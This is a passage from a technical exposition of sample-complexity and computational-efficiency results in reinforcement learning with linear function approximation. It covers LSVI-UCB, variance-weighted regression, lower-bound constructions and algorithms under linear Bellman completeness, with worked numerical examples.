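The two conditions nearly coincide if completeness must hold for every policy, not only the maximizing one. Jin and colleagues prove that the transitions are then linear whenever each state has two actions with different features. Because two actions in a state s₀ have different features, some linear function has values at them that differ by exactly 1. If two policies differ only in which of these actions they take in s₀, the function's Bellman updates under the two policies differ by P(s₀ | s, a). Both updates are linear in φ, so P(s₀ | s, a) is too. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that some papers call this stronger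 condition "linear Bellman completeness".

A linear MDP allows exploration bonuses because its Bellman updates are linear for every value function V. Linear Bellman completeness guarantees linear updates only for linear functions, and adding an uncertainty bonus to a linear function generally makes it nonlinear. Zanette and colleagues therefore avoid bonuses in their algorithm, ELEANOR. It searches over the weights of all H steps at once for the combination with the highest starting value that remains consistent with the data. Its regret is smaller than that of the bonus-based method below by a factor of √d, but nobody knew how to run it efficiently.

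### LSVI-UCB step by step

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), follows the same plan as UCBVI. It replaces the table of observed frequencies with a regression. Before each episode it works backwards from step H and computes

Λ = I + Σ φφᵀ,  w = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ × [r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′)],

Q̂ₕ(s, a) = min{ H, ⟨w, φ(s, a)⟩ + βu(s, a) },  u(s, a) = √(φ(s, a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s, a)).

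The sums run over the agent's past visits to step h. The vector w solves a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. V̂ₕ and the agent's actions follow from Q̂ₕ as in UCBVI.

The quantity 1/u² acts as a sample count in the direction of φ(s, a). If each state-action pair has its own indicator feature, Λ is diagonal with entries N + 1, and the bonus is β/√(N + 1), much like UCBVI's. In the earlier two-feature example, suppose the agent has waited in *low* 99 times and acted in *high* 99 times, so both diagonal entries are 100. For *try*, u² = ¼ × (1/100 + 1/100) = 0.005, so 1/u² is 200 even though the agent has never taken that action. The bonus is called elliptical because feature vectors with the same u lie on an ellipse.

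The proof first bounds the difference between ⟨w, φ⟩ and the true update r + PV̂. This step requires linearity, which makes the true update an exact linear function of φ, so the regression's only systematic error is a small one from the ridge penalty. The remaining error is noise from the random next states. For a function V fixed in advance, a standard inequality for regression with adaptively chosen inputs bounds this noise by about H√(dL) × u, where L is of order log(dHK/δ).

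As in the tabular case, V̂ is not fixed in advance, so Jin and colleagues prove the inequality for every function that V̂ could be. The d weights in w and the d × d matrix β²Λ⁻¹ inside the bonus determine each such function, so a fine grid over about d² numbers contains a close approximation to every possible V̂. The size of this grid, called a covering number, has a logarithm of order d². Requiring the inequality to hold for the whole grid adds a term proportional to this logarithm to the squared error, which rises from about H²d to about H²d². The covering argument therefore increases β by a factor of √d, from order H√(dL) to order dH√L.

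From there, the argument for UCBVI carries over. Each Q̂ is at least Q⋆ by backward induction, and the regret is at most 2β times the sum of u over all visits, plus a smaller noise term. In the tabular proof we bounded the corresponding sum by counting visits. That is impossible here because the agent may never see the same feature vector twice. The elliptical potential lemma replaces the counting. At each step h, it gives

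u₁² + u₂² + … + u_K² ≤ 2 log(det Λ_final / det Λ_initial) ≤ 2d log(1 + K).

The proof uses the fact that adding φφᵀ to Λ multiplies its determinant by 1 + u². Since u² is at most 1, it is also at most 2 log(1 + u²), and summing these logarithms gives the first inequality. The second holds because the determinant is the product of d eigenvalues, which all start at 1 and cannot exceed 1 + K.

An agent can be very uncertain only a limited number of times. With d = 50 and a million episodes, the sum of u² at any one step is at most 1,382, so the uncertainty u at that step can exceed ½ in at most about 5,500 episodes, even if all million feature vectors are different.

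By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of u at one step is at most √(2dK log(1 + K)). Multiplying by H steps and by β ≈ dH gives LSVI-UCB's regret of Õ(√(d³H⁴K)). Under this bound, reducing the average loss per episode to ε takes d³H⁴/ε² episodes. (Jin and colleagues' remark has H³ instead of H⁴, but dividing their regret bound by K gives H⁴.) For d = 50, H = 20 and ε = 1, that is 125,000 × 160,000 = 2 × 10¹⁰ episodes.

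### Weighting the regression by variance

LSVI-UCB's bound has an unnecessary factor of √(dH). The √H has the same cause as in the first bound for UCBVI, and the √d comes from the covering argument. The LSVI-UCB++ algorithm of He et al. removes both.

For the √H, they weight the regression. The next state's value varies a lot after some actions and hardly at all after others, and an observation with little noise is more informative. LSVI-UCB++ therefore divides each squared error in the regression by σ², an estimate of the variance of the next state's value. In effect this replaces φ with φ/σ, and the noise now has a variance of about 1 instead of up to H². The bonus becomes of order √d × σ × u, where u is the uncertainty of the rescaled vector φ/σ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of bonuses by

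√d × √(Σ σ²) × √(Σ u²).

The elliptical potential lemma, applied at each of the H steps, limits Σ u² to order dH. The argument that improved UCBVI shows that the variances in one episode add up to about H², so Σ σ² is of order H²K when K is large. Multiplying the square roots of these two sums by the confidence radius, which is of order √d, gives a regret bound of order d√(H³K).

This calculation assumes a bonus proportional to √d, without the extra √d from the covering argument. To avoid that factor, He and colleagues split V̂ into V⋆ and V̂ − V⋆, as Azar and colleagues did in the tabular case. Only V̂ − V⋆ then needs a cover, and its contribution becomes negligible as the agent learns.

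The algorithm assigns each observation's weight once and cannot revise it. The weight must allow for the variance of V̂ − V⋆ in all later episodes, so this difference must never grow. LSVI-UCB++ ensures this by never raising an estimate above its previous value. But V̂ is then the minimum of all its earlier versions, and a cover has to allow for each one. With a new version in every episode, the logarithm of the covering number would grow in proportion to K. The algorithm therefore updates its estimates only when the determinant of Λ has doubled at some step, which happens at most about dH log K times. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Hu and colleagues, 2022) had announced the same rate, but its first proof contained an error, which Hu and colleagues repaired by using He and colleagues' rare updates.

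At d = 50, H = 20 and ε = 1, the new leading term gives d²H³/ε² = 2 × 10⁷ episodes, a thousand times fewer than LSVI-UCB's. The full regret bound over K episodes, however, is d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸ up to logarithmic factors, and the second term is 2 × 10²². Regret cannot exceed HK, so the bound is trivial until K reaches 10²¹. It becomes better than LSVI-UCB's only after about d¹¹H¹², or 2 × 10³⁴, episodes. He and colleagues' theorem therefore does not guarantee a good policy after 2 × 10⁷ episodes, and that number is instead a benchmark for the best possible rate.

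### The matching lower bound

Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no algorithm for linear mixture MDPs can have worst-case regret below order d√(H³K), and gave an algorithm that matches this rate. The problems they used to prove the lower bound are also linear MDPs, so the bound applies to both models.

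In these problems, the agent moves along a chain and at each step has a chance of about 1/H of jumping to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 for every remaining step. An action is a list of d − 1 signs, each plus or minus. Each sign raises the chance of jumping by a small amount η if it matches a hidden sign for that step, and lowers it by η otherwise. An event with probability 1/H has a variance of about 1/H, so the agent can learn the hidden signs from K episodes only if η is at least of order 1/√(HK). If η is just below that size, the agent gets a constant fraction of the signs wrong. This reduces the chance of jumping by about dη at each of H steps, and a missed jump loses the agent about H in reward, so the loss per episode is of order dηH² = d√(H³/K). The total loss over K episodes is then of order d√(H³K).

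The construction needs 2^(d−1) actions, about 560 trillion for d = 50. The argument does not apply when there are only a few actions, and a table with d entries then gives the weaker lower bound √(dH³K). A simulator does not remove the quadratic dependence on d. *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (2022) proves that a planner with a generative model needs on the order of d²H³/ε² queries in the worst case.

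### When features beat a table

Every finite MDP is a linear MDP with d = SA. The feature vector φ(s, a) has a 1 in the entry for that state and action and zeros elsewhere, and the matching entries of μₕ(s′) and θₕ are the transition probability and the reward. But with 100 states, 4 actions and H = 20, d is 400, and the linear rate d²H³ is 1.28 billion episodes at ε = 1, compared with 3.2 million for a tabular algorithm. The linear rate is larger because it must hold for every set of 400 features, including those in the hard problems above, whereas a tabular algorithm can rely on its features never overlapping.

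The linear rate is better only when d² is smaller than SA. LSVI-UCB's bound requires a much greater reduction in dimension:

| Algorithm | Leading term, in episodes | d = 50, H = 20, ε = 1 | Better than the tabular rate when |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | d³H⁴/ε² | 2 × 10¹⁰ | SA exceeds d³H = 2.5 million |
| LSVI-UCB++ | d²H³/ε² | 2 × 10⁷ | SA exceeds d² = 2,500 |

A linear MDP needs at least S/U features, which often rules out enormous savings such as using fifty features for a problem with 10¹⁷⁰ states. Together with the condition d² < SA, this limit means that a linear MDP can improve on the tabular rate only if S is below about AU². With 4 actions that each have at most 10 possible outcomes, the problem must have fewer than about 400 states. Large savings are possible only when a single action can lead to a great many states.

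### Bounds that depend on the gap

Gap-dependent bounds for linear MDPs depend on the minimum gap Δ, the smallest positive gap over all states, actions and steps. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives a regret bound for LSVI-UCB of order d³H⁵/Δ, up to logarithms, and a lower bound of order dH/Δ. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026) narrowed this difference in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* by proving that a slightly modified LSVI-UCB++ has expected regret Õ(d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵).

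The proof uses only the part of each episode from the first wrong action onwards. Let M be the number of episodes with such an action, and X the total amount by which the agent overestimates its values at those moments. The agent takes a wrong action only if it overestimates by at least Δ, so X is at least ΔM. A variance argument like the one above shows that X is at most about d√(H³M), plus the lower-order term. Substituting M ≤ X/Δ and dropping the lower-order term gives X ≤ d√(H³X/Δ), so X is at most about d²H³/Δ.

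They also raised the lower bound for all algorithms to order dH³(log K)/Δ, so the leading terms of the upper and lower bounds now differ only by a factor of d, apart from logarithms. They proved a lower bound of d²H³/Δ for a broad class of algorithms that keep adding elliptical bonuses, including LSVI-UCB++. Removing the last factor of d, if that is possible, would therefore require a different way of exploring. The lower-order term again limits the practical value of the new bound for LSVI-UCB++, which improves on the old one for LSVI-UCB only when Δ is below about 1/d³, or 0.000008 for d = 50.

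### When the model is only approximately linear

Real transition probabilities are unlikely to be exactly linear in any features that a designer chooses. Jin and colleagues consider an MDP whose rewards and transition distributions are within ζ of linear ones, measuring the distance between distributions in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. With a larger bonus, LSVI-UCB then has a regret of

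Õ(√(d³H⁴K) + ζdH²K).

The second term grows linearly with K, so the bound on average loss never falls below about ζdH², however much data the agent collects. For d = 50 and H = 20, this is 20,000ζ. Guaranteeing an average loss of at most ε = 1 then requires ζ to be below 0.00005. At ζ = 0.001 the bound reaches 20, which is uninformative because the maximum total reward is also 20.

The errors have such a large effect because they need not cancel. Random noise in k observations partly averages out, but errors of size ζH in the regression targets can all shift a prediction in the same direction, by as much as ζH√(dk) × u in total. Since u shrinks roughly like √(d/k) on average, the prediction error stays near ζdH at each step instead of tending to zero, and it adds up to ζdH² over H steps.

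Zanette and colleagues instead measure the violation by the inherent Bellman error, the largest distance between the Bellman update of a linear function and the closest linear function. It is zero exactly when linear Bellman completeness holds. An inherent Bellman error of I adds about √d × HIK to ELEANOR's regret. In the running example, the average loss is then about 141 × I, so I must be below 0.007 to keep the loss below 1. The added regret grows more slowly with d than LSVI-UCB's, but it is still linear in K. Zanette and colleagues also proved a lower bound showing that the amplification by √d is unavoidable in the worst case. The later algorithm in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) also has error terms that grow linearly over time.

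Another option is to replace the linear formula. Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs*, call linear transition models "fundamentally restrictive". They study a model in which the probability of s′ is proportional to exp⟨φ(s, a, s′), θₕ⟩. For any weights, the exponential keeps every probability positive, and dividing by the total makes them sum to 1. Their algorithm has regret Õ(dH²σ̄√K), where σ̄ is the typical standard deviation of the next state's optimal value as a fraction of H, and they prove a matching lower bound. On their hardest problems, σ̄ is of order 1/√H, which gives d√(H³K), the same rate as for linear MDPs. The agent must still know the right features in advance, and the algorithm begins with an exploration phase whose length can grow exponentially with the size of the weights θₕ.

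## Why is a linear optimal value function not enough?

The linear MDP assumption restricts every reward and transition, but an agent that knows the optimal Q-function can act optimally without knowing either. A natural weaker assumption is therefore that only Q⋆ is linear, so that Q⋆ₕ(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θₕ⟩ for known features φ with d entries and unknown weights θₕ. In supervised learning, an assumption of this kind is enough to learn from a number of examples that doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. If the labels have no noise, d examples with linearly independent features determine the weights exactly. With noisy labels, about d/ε² examples bring the error down to ε (Chaudhry and Ren, *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade).

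The same holds in reinforcement learning if an episode has only one step, because the reward is then a noisy label for Q⋆. In longer episodes, the total reward that follows a state and action is an unbiased sample of Q⋆ only if the agent acts optimally for the rest of the episode, which it has not yet learned to do. In the worst case, this raises the number of episodes needed from polynomial to exponential in the smaller of d and H.

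### Three lower bounds

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) studied values that are only approximately linear in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* Their MDP is a binary tree with H levels, where the agent goes left or right at each step. One of the 2^(H−1) leaves gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. The agent knows the whole tree but not which leaf gives the reward. Each failed episode rules out only one leaf, so finding a policy within ½ of optimal with probability 0.9 takes at least 0.9 × 2^(H−1) episodes in the worst case.

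The features do not help, even though the Q-function of every policy is within δ of a linear function. At each level, only one state and action lead towards the leaf with the reward, so a policy's Q-function is zero everywhere else. Suppose the features are unit vectors whose inner products with one another are at most δ in absolute value. We can then fit the Q-function to within δ by using as weights the feature vector of that one state and action, multiplied by its value. About 11H/δ² dimensions are enough to provide such vectors for the whole tree. With H = 50 and δ = 0.1, the agent has about 55,000 features but needs at least 5 × 10¹⁴ episodes.

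The problem remains even when the optimal value function is exactly linear. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that a learner can still need a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and H. Their result holds even if the learner has a generative model, transitions are deterministic and only the last step's rewards are random, but it requires exponentially many actions. One action is best in every ordinary state. At the first step it is better than the others by at least ¼, and this advantage shrinks by a constant factor at each later step. In one version, the factor is 1.5, and the other actions have a chance of at most ⅓ × 1.5^(−H) of producing a reward at the last step. For H = 50, that chance is less than one in a billion per query.

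This proof relies on tiny differences between actions, but *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that the online problem can be hard even when the gap is large. In its MDPs, Q⋆ is exactly linear and every wrong action is worse than the best one by at least 1/24, whatever the values of d and H. There are again exponentially many actions, and transitions are random. Finding a policy within 0.05 of optimal, even with probability 0.1, takes a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and H.

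### An MDP with a hidden action

Wang and colleagues begin with m unit vectors v₁, …, vₘ in d dimensions. At most d vectors can be orthogonal, but many more can be nearly orthogonal. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, m can be as large as e^(d/288) if we allow inner products between −1/6 and 1/6. For d = 8,000, this gives about 1.2 trillion vectors.

The MDP has one state and one action for each vector, plus a terminal state in which the agent can gain nothing more. Each episode starts in a random non-terminal state. One action, a⋆, is secretly the best, and we write v⋆ for its vector. When the agent takes action j in state i, the outcome depends on

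p = ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ + 1/3,

which lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Before the last step, the rules are as follows:

- The hidden action a⋆ gives a reward of p and moves the agent to the terminal state.
- Any other action j gives a negative reward of −p/3. It moves the agent to state j with probability p, and otherwise to the terminal state.
- The action with the same number as the current state is an exception. It gives a reward of 1/8 and moves the agent to the terminal state.

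Taking a⋆ is optimal, so the value of state j is ⟨vⱼ, v⋆⟩ + 1/3. For a wrong action j, the Bellman equation then gives

Q⋆(i, j) = −p/3 + p(⟨vⱼ, v⋆⟩ + 1/3) = p⟨vⱼ, v⋆⟩.

The negative reward cancels the 1/3, leaving an expression that is linear in the feature vector p × vⱼ, with v⋆ as the weights. The same formula works for a⋆ because ⟨v⋆, v⋆⟩ = 1. The repeated action needs one extra feature. Rewards at the last step equal this formula, which completes the induction. The hidden action has value at least 1/6, the repeated action 1/8 and every other action at most ½ × 1/6 = 1/12, so the gap is at least 1/6 − 1/8 = 1/24.

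The agent can calculate every feature vector in advance, but its observations contain almost no information about v⋆. The reward and transition probability of a wrong action depend only on vᵢ and vⱼ, which the agent already knows, so trying action j reveals only whether j is the hidden action. The value p⟨vⱼ, v⋆⟩ contains information about v⋆, but the agent can observe it only by playing a⋆ next. The only other source of information is the last step, which the agent rarely reaches because its chance of staying out of the terminal state falls by at least half with every move.

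An episode therefore tests fewer than two candidate actions on average (at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + …). With d = 8,000 and H = 50, 100 billion episodes test at most 200 billion of the 1.2 trillion actions. If every action is equally likely to be the hidden one, the agent has at most about a 17% chance of having tried it and about a 0.02% chance of ever having reached the last step. In supervised learning, 8,001 noise-free labels would determine the weights.

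With a generative model, the learner could get those labels by querying states at the last step, where rewards equal Q⋆. It could then solve for the weights after at most 8,001 queries. The generative model exponentially reduces the number of samples needed here, whereas in finite MDPs it reduces the worst-case number only slightly.

### How errors multiply

These lower bounds apply to every algorithm. One standard algorithm that can fail is least-squares value iteration, which is the backward regression in LSVI-UCB without the bonus. At the last step, Q⋆ is the expected reward, so the regression has the right targets. At earlier steps, if the next-step estimate is wrong by up to e, the errors in the targets can be as large as e and may not be linear in the features.

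Weisz and colleagues bound the effect for a learner with a generative model that chooses the most informative states and actions to sample. Deviations of size e at those points can still combine to shift a prediction elsewhere by √(2d) × e. Writing eₕ for the largest error at step h, and β for the noise left in the targets after averaging, they obtain

eₕ ≤ (2 + √(2d)) eₕ₊₁ + √(2d) β.

With d = 50, the multiplier is 12. Even without further noise, an error of 0.001 can grow to 0.012, 0.14, 1.7 and 21 in four backward steps, and 21 is more than the maximum total reward for H = 20. The algorithm can still succeed if it starts with extremely accurate estimates, but the guarantee then requires about H⁵(2d)^(H+1)/ε² queries, where (2d)^(H+1) alone is 10⁴² in this example.

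Under linear Bellman completeness, the regression adds only its own noise, and the bound becomes eₕ ≤ eₕ₊₁ + √(2d) β. With β = 0.001, the bound grows by 0.01 per step and reaches 0.2 after twenty steps.

A multiplier of 12 is a worst case, and in the earlier two-state example of fitted Q-iteration, the error grew by only a fifth per step. Some growth also appears in experiments. Chaudhry and Ren describe a test on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, in which researchers used fitted Q-iteration to estimate the value of a fixed policy. The features came from a neural network already trained to evaluate that policy, so the true Q-function should have been close to linear in them. A million samples from the policy itself gave the most accurate estimates, and adding data from random behaviour made them much worse. Adding such data would not normally do this much harm in supervised learning with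 a truly linear target. The experiment is consistent with error amplification but does not show that the error grows exponentially with H.

### What restores polynomial sample complexity

The number of samples becomes polynomial again under any of the following sets of conditions. In the last row, the degree of the polynomial grows with the number of actions.

| What is linear | Other conditions | Access to data |
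|---|---|---|
| Q⋆ | Transitions and rewards are deterministic | Online |
| Q⋆ | Every wrong action is worse by at least ρ | Generative model |
| Q⋆ | A gap of ρ, and a limit on rare, extreme losses or feature values | Online |
| The Q-function of every policy | Any deviation from linearity is very small | Online |
| Q⋆ and V⋆, in all states | The agent knows all features in advance | Online |
| V⋆ in all states; Q⋆ and V⋆ in reachable states; or Q⋆ with deterministic transitions | The number of actions is fixed | Simulator that can return to visited states |

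Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy proved the deterministic case in 2013. Without randomness, the agent gets a new, exact linear equation for the weights whenever an episode earns less than it predicted. There can be only as many independent equations as weights, so the agent makes few mistakes. This argument fails for the MDPs of Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári because their last-step rewards are random, although they are otherwise deterministic.

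Du and colleagues show that, with a generative model, a gap of ρ stops errors from compounding across steps. The learner works backwards from the last step. At each step, it picks d state–action pairs such that every other feature vector is a linear combination of theirs, with coefficients between −1 and 1. It samples each pair many times, following the policy it has already found for later steps, and averages the returns. If each of the d averages is within ρ/(2d) of the truth, every estimated value is within ρ/2, which is accurate enough to identify the best action. The policy for that step is then exactly optimal, so returns sampled at the step before it are unbiased estimates of Q⋆. The number of samples needed is polynomial in d, H and 1/ρ. An online learner cannot use this method because it cannot choose which states to sample.

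Wang and colleagues assume a condition on rare events instead of a generative model. One version requires that, at every step and for every policy, the mean squared difference between the policy's value and the optimal value is at most a constant times the square of the mean difference. If a policy loses the same amount in a fraction q of cases and nothing otherwise, the ratio of the mean square to the squared mean is 1/q. In the hidden-action MDP, q at least halves with each step, so the constant would have to be exponentially large. The other version, which Gaussian features satisfy, places a similar limit on the fourth powers of linear functions of the features.

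Assuming that every policy has a linear Q-function solves the problem of missing labels in another way. Once the learner has fixed a policy for the later steps, following it gives unbiased samples of its Q-function, which is linear even if the policy is not optimal. With a generative model, Du and colleagues can therefore limit the additional loss at each of the H steps to ε/H, for a total of at most ε. The number of actions doesn't matter, so a large action set alone cannot explain the exponential lower bounds.

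Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023) proved in *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs* that an online learner also needs only polynomially many samples. Linear $q^\pi$-realizability is a weaker assumption than a linear MDP. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while another gives no reward but leads to a state where every action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Both actions have value 1 under every policy, so they can have the same features. In a linear MDP, however, actions with the same features must have the same expected reward and the same distribution over next states, which these two do not. The two actions no longer differ if we skip the intermediate state and count its reward as part of the action that led there.

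Weisz and colleagues show that without such states, where the choice of action hardly affects the value under any policy, the MDP would be a linear MDP up to small errors. Their algorithm starts with a guess about which states to skip, applies a version of ELEANOR to the rest, and revises the guess when it is inconsistent with the data. The algorithm is not computationally efficient. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) reports that no known online algorithm for the general problem has both polynomial sample complexity and polynomial running time.

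The table's limit on approximation error is essential, because the binary tree also has nearly linear values for every policy. With a generative model, known algorithms find a policy whose loss is of order √d times the approximation error. In the tree with 55,000 features and an error of 0.1, that product is about 23, which exceeds the maximum total reward of 1.

Assuming that every policy has a linear value function is also not enough when the learner has only a fixed dataset. Chaudhry and Ren cite a theorem of Wang, Foster and Kakade that evaluating a policy can take a number of samples exponential in H, even if the data cover every direction of the feature space. Avoiding this exponential requirement takes stronger coverage. *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for data with suitable coverage and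 proves that the number of samples must grow at least as fast as 1/ε².

**Linear Q⋆ and V⋆ together.** If V⋆ is also linear, with V⋆(s) = ⟨ψ(s), w⟩ for known features ψ, the Bellman equation becomes

⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩ = r(s, a) + ⟨E[ψ(s′)], w⟩.

Because the maximum over next actions has disappeared, every observed transition gives a noisy linear equation for θ and w, whether or not the agent acts optimally afterwards. Simon Du and others showed in 2021 that polynomially many online episodes are enough for any number of actions if both functions are linear in all states and the agent knows all the features in advance.

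The 2021 result requires the optimal value to be linear in the features in all states. In the hidden-action MDP, the optimal value of state i is ⟨vᵢ, v⋆⟩ + 1/3, which is linear in vᵢ and a constant feature, except in the state with the same number as a⋆. There the formula gives 4/3, but the true value is 1/8. The agent can be in that state only if the episode starts there, which has a probability of one in 1.2 trillion when d = 8,000. Without this exception, the 2021 result would apply and the problem would be easy.

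Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021) proved a general version of this separation in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*. If Q⋆ and V⋆ are linear only in the states that the agent can reach, the worst-case number of queries is exponential even with a generative model, once there are about min(d^(1/4), √H) actions. Linearity in unreachable states therefore helps the learner a great deal, but it may be hard to design features that provide it. In robotics, for example, the set of reachable positions can have a complicated shape, which the features would have to reflect.

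**Few actions.** The same lower bound holds if only Q⋆ or only V⋆ is linear, even with deterministic transitions. The earlier proofs needed exponentially many actions to construct a hard problem, but this one needs only ten, ignoring constants, when d = 10,000 and H = 100. Replacing each choice among A actions with log₂A yes-or-no choices does not avoid the bound in general. The intermediate choices would need features of their own, and the bound rules out any general way to build a small enough set of features.

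For a fixed number of actions A, Weisz and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of queries that is polynomial in (dH/ε)^A. It applies to all the cases in the last row of the table, and the simulator only has to return to states that the learner has already seen. The bound grows exponentially with A, and with d = 50, H = 20, ε = 1 and four actions, (dH/ε)^A is already 10¹². Weisz and colleagues leave open whether polynomially many queries are enough when only Q⋆ is linear, transitions are random and the number of actions is fixed.

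## Can these bounds be reached in polynomial time?

The bounds so far count episodes or simulator queries and ignore computation. A problem may need little data but a great deal of computation. In the logic problem 3-SAT, the input is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₄ or not x₇", each with three yes-or-no variables, and the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. A formula with 100 variables can fit on a page and contains all the information needed to solve the problem, but there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible choices of values. Similarly, a learner may have enough data to identify a good policy but no fast way to find it. An algorithm is computationally efficient if its running time is polynomial in d, H, 1/ε and, in most definitions, the number of actions A.

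### Local and global optimism

LSVI-UCB is efficient in linear MDPs because its bonus lets it handle the steps one at a time. Each step needs a single ridge regression, which has an explicit solution. The regression targets require V̂ only at next states the agent has already visited, and computing V̂ at one state takes about Ad² operations. After k episodes, an update therefore takes about d²AHk operations, however many states there are. With d = 50, A = 4 and H = 20, an update after a million episodes takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. If there are too many actions to check one by one, the algorithm also needs a subroutine that finds the best action in a given state.

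In *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, Golowich and Moitra (2024) call this use of bonuses local optimism. ELEANOR's search over the weights of all H steps at once is an example of global optimism. GOLF, an algorithm for general function classes, also uses global optimism.

Such a search is hard because efficient methods for large optimization problems usually rely on convexity, and the set of weight combinations consistent with the data is generally not convex. The average of two consistent combinations can be inconsistent. Suppose an action at step 1 has feature 1, gives no reward and always leads to the same state at step 2, which has two actions whose single features are 1 and −1. If the weight at step 2 is w₂, the better action there is worth |w₂|, so consistency requires w₁ = |w₂|. The pairs (1, 1) and (1, −1) satisfy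 this equation, but their average, (1, 0), does not. Exhaustive search is also impractical. With d = 50 and H = 20 there are 1,000 weights, and trying only two values for each gives about 10³⁰¹ combinations.

With nonlinear functions, even a single regression can be intractable in the worst case, as Golowich and Moitra note for shallow neural networks.

### Efficient algorithms under linear Bellman completeness

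Under linear Bellman completeness, the bonuses of LSVI-UCB no longer work. Suppose states P and Q each have one action and share the same features. P leads to a state with features (½, ½), while Q leads with equal probability to a state with features (1, 0) or one with features (0, 1). The expected next features are (½, ½) in both cases, so every linear function has the same expected next value from P as from Q, as completeness requires. But if Λ is the identity matrix, the uncertainty u is about 0.71 at (½, ½) and 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The expected next bonus therefore differs between P and Q, so no function of their features can represent it. This cannot happen in a linear MDP, because P and Q would have the same transition probabilities.

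Another common approach is to build a policy cover, a small set of policies that together reach every part of the state space that any policy can reach easily. The usual proofs ignore rarely reached states by using a truncated MDP in which those states end the episode. Golowich and Moitra point out that truncation can destroy linear Bellman completeness too. An early efficient algorithm, FRANCIS, avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can reach every direction of the feature space. In a finite MDP, this means that for each state, some policy reaches it with at least a certain probability.

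**Few actions.** Completeness does allow some nonlinear bonuses. It guarantees that, for any weights θ, the expected value of max_{a′} ⟨φ(s′, a′), θ⟩ at the next state s′ is linear in the current features, even though the maximum itself usually isn't. Golowich and Moitra constructed exploration bonuses whose expected value at the next state is also linear. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of optimal using (HdA/ε)^O(A) samples and operations, which is polynomial only if the number of actions A is fixed. With d = 50, H = 20, ε = 1 and four actions, HdA/ε is 4,000, and its fourth power is already 2.6 × 10¹⁴. ELEANOR's sample bound does not grow exponentially with A, so this dependence may come from the method rather than the problem.

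*Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics*, by Wu, Sekhari and colleagues, allows any number of actions, random rewards and random starting states, but requires deterministic transitions. Its algorithm explores by adding random noise to the regression weights, so that unfamiliar actions sometimes look good. It adds noise only in directions absent from the data, because noise in every direction would have to exceed the estimation error at each step, and the weights could then grow exponentially with H. The noise does not affect an episode that stays within the familiar directions. Any other episode adds a new direction at some step, which can happen at most dH times (1,000 in the running example). The regret is of order d²√(H³K) for large K, which gives an average loss of 1 after d⁴H³ = 5 × 10¹⁰ episodes.

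Wu and colleagues also avoid Golowich and Moitra's assumption that the weight vector of every relevant value function has bounded length, which can be restrictive. Suppose 100 states all lead to one state with a reward of 1, and each state has its own indicator feature. The next-step values need one weight of 1, while the current-step values need 100 such weights, so the length of the weight vector grows from 1 to √100 = 10 in one backward step.

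Their algorithm still relies on a subroutine that searches all states and actions for the features that point furthest in a given direction. This may be impossible when the state space is huge or unknown. The algorithm in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) only has to find the best action in a given state, as LSVI-UCB does. For each step in turn, it builds a small set of policies such that the expected features of any other policy are approximately a combination, with bounded coefficients, of the expected features of policies in the set. It then estimates the weights of the immediate rewards and plans as if the rewards were deterministic, which removes the need to bound the weights of the Q-functions. The number of samples and the running time are polynomial in d, H and 1/ε. For random transitions and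 many actions, nobody has found an efficient algorithm or proved that none exists.

### Linear values for every policy, and changing rewards

*Frozen Policy Iteration* makes progress under the other main assumption, that every policy has a linear Q-function. This setting is difficult because the return from an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so old data become misleading when the policy changes. An agent with a simulator can solve this by returning to the same state and sampling again, but an online agent may never see that state twice.

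The algorithm tries any action whose value is still uncertain and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. After each episode, it finds the last step at which the chosen action was uncertain and stores only the return from that step onwards. At all later steps the agent was in well-explored states, where the algorithm no longer changes its policy. Because transitions are deterministic, repeating the stored action would lead through the same states and actions, so the stored return remains an unbiased sample of the action's value. The regret is of order d√(H⁶K), so the running example needs 1.6 × 10¹¹ episodes to reach an average loss of 1.

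The assumption of deterministic transitions roughly fits several widely used simulators. According to the same paper, randomness in standard control tasks such as CartPole and in the MuJoCo robot simulator comes mainly from the starting position. Atari games are also deterministic if researchers turn off "sticky actions", a setting that randomly repeats the previous action.

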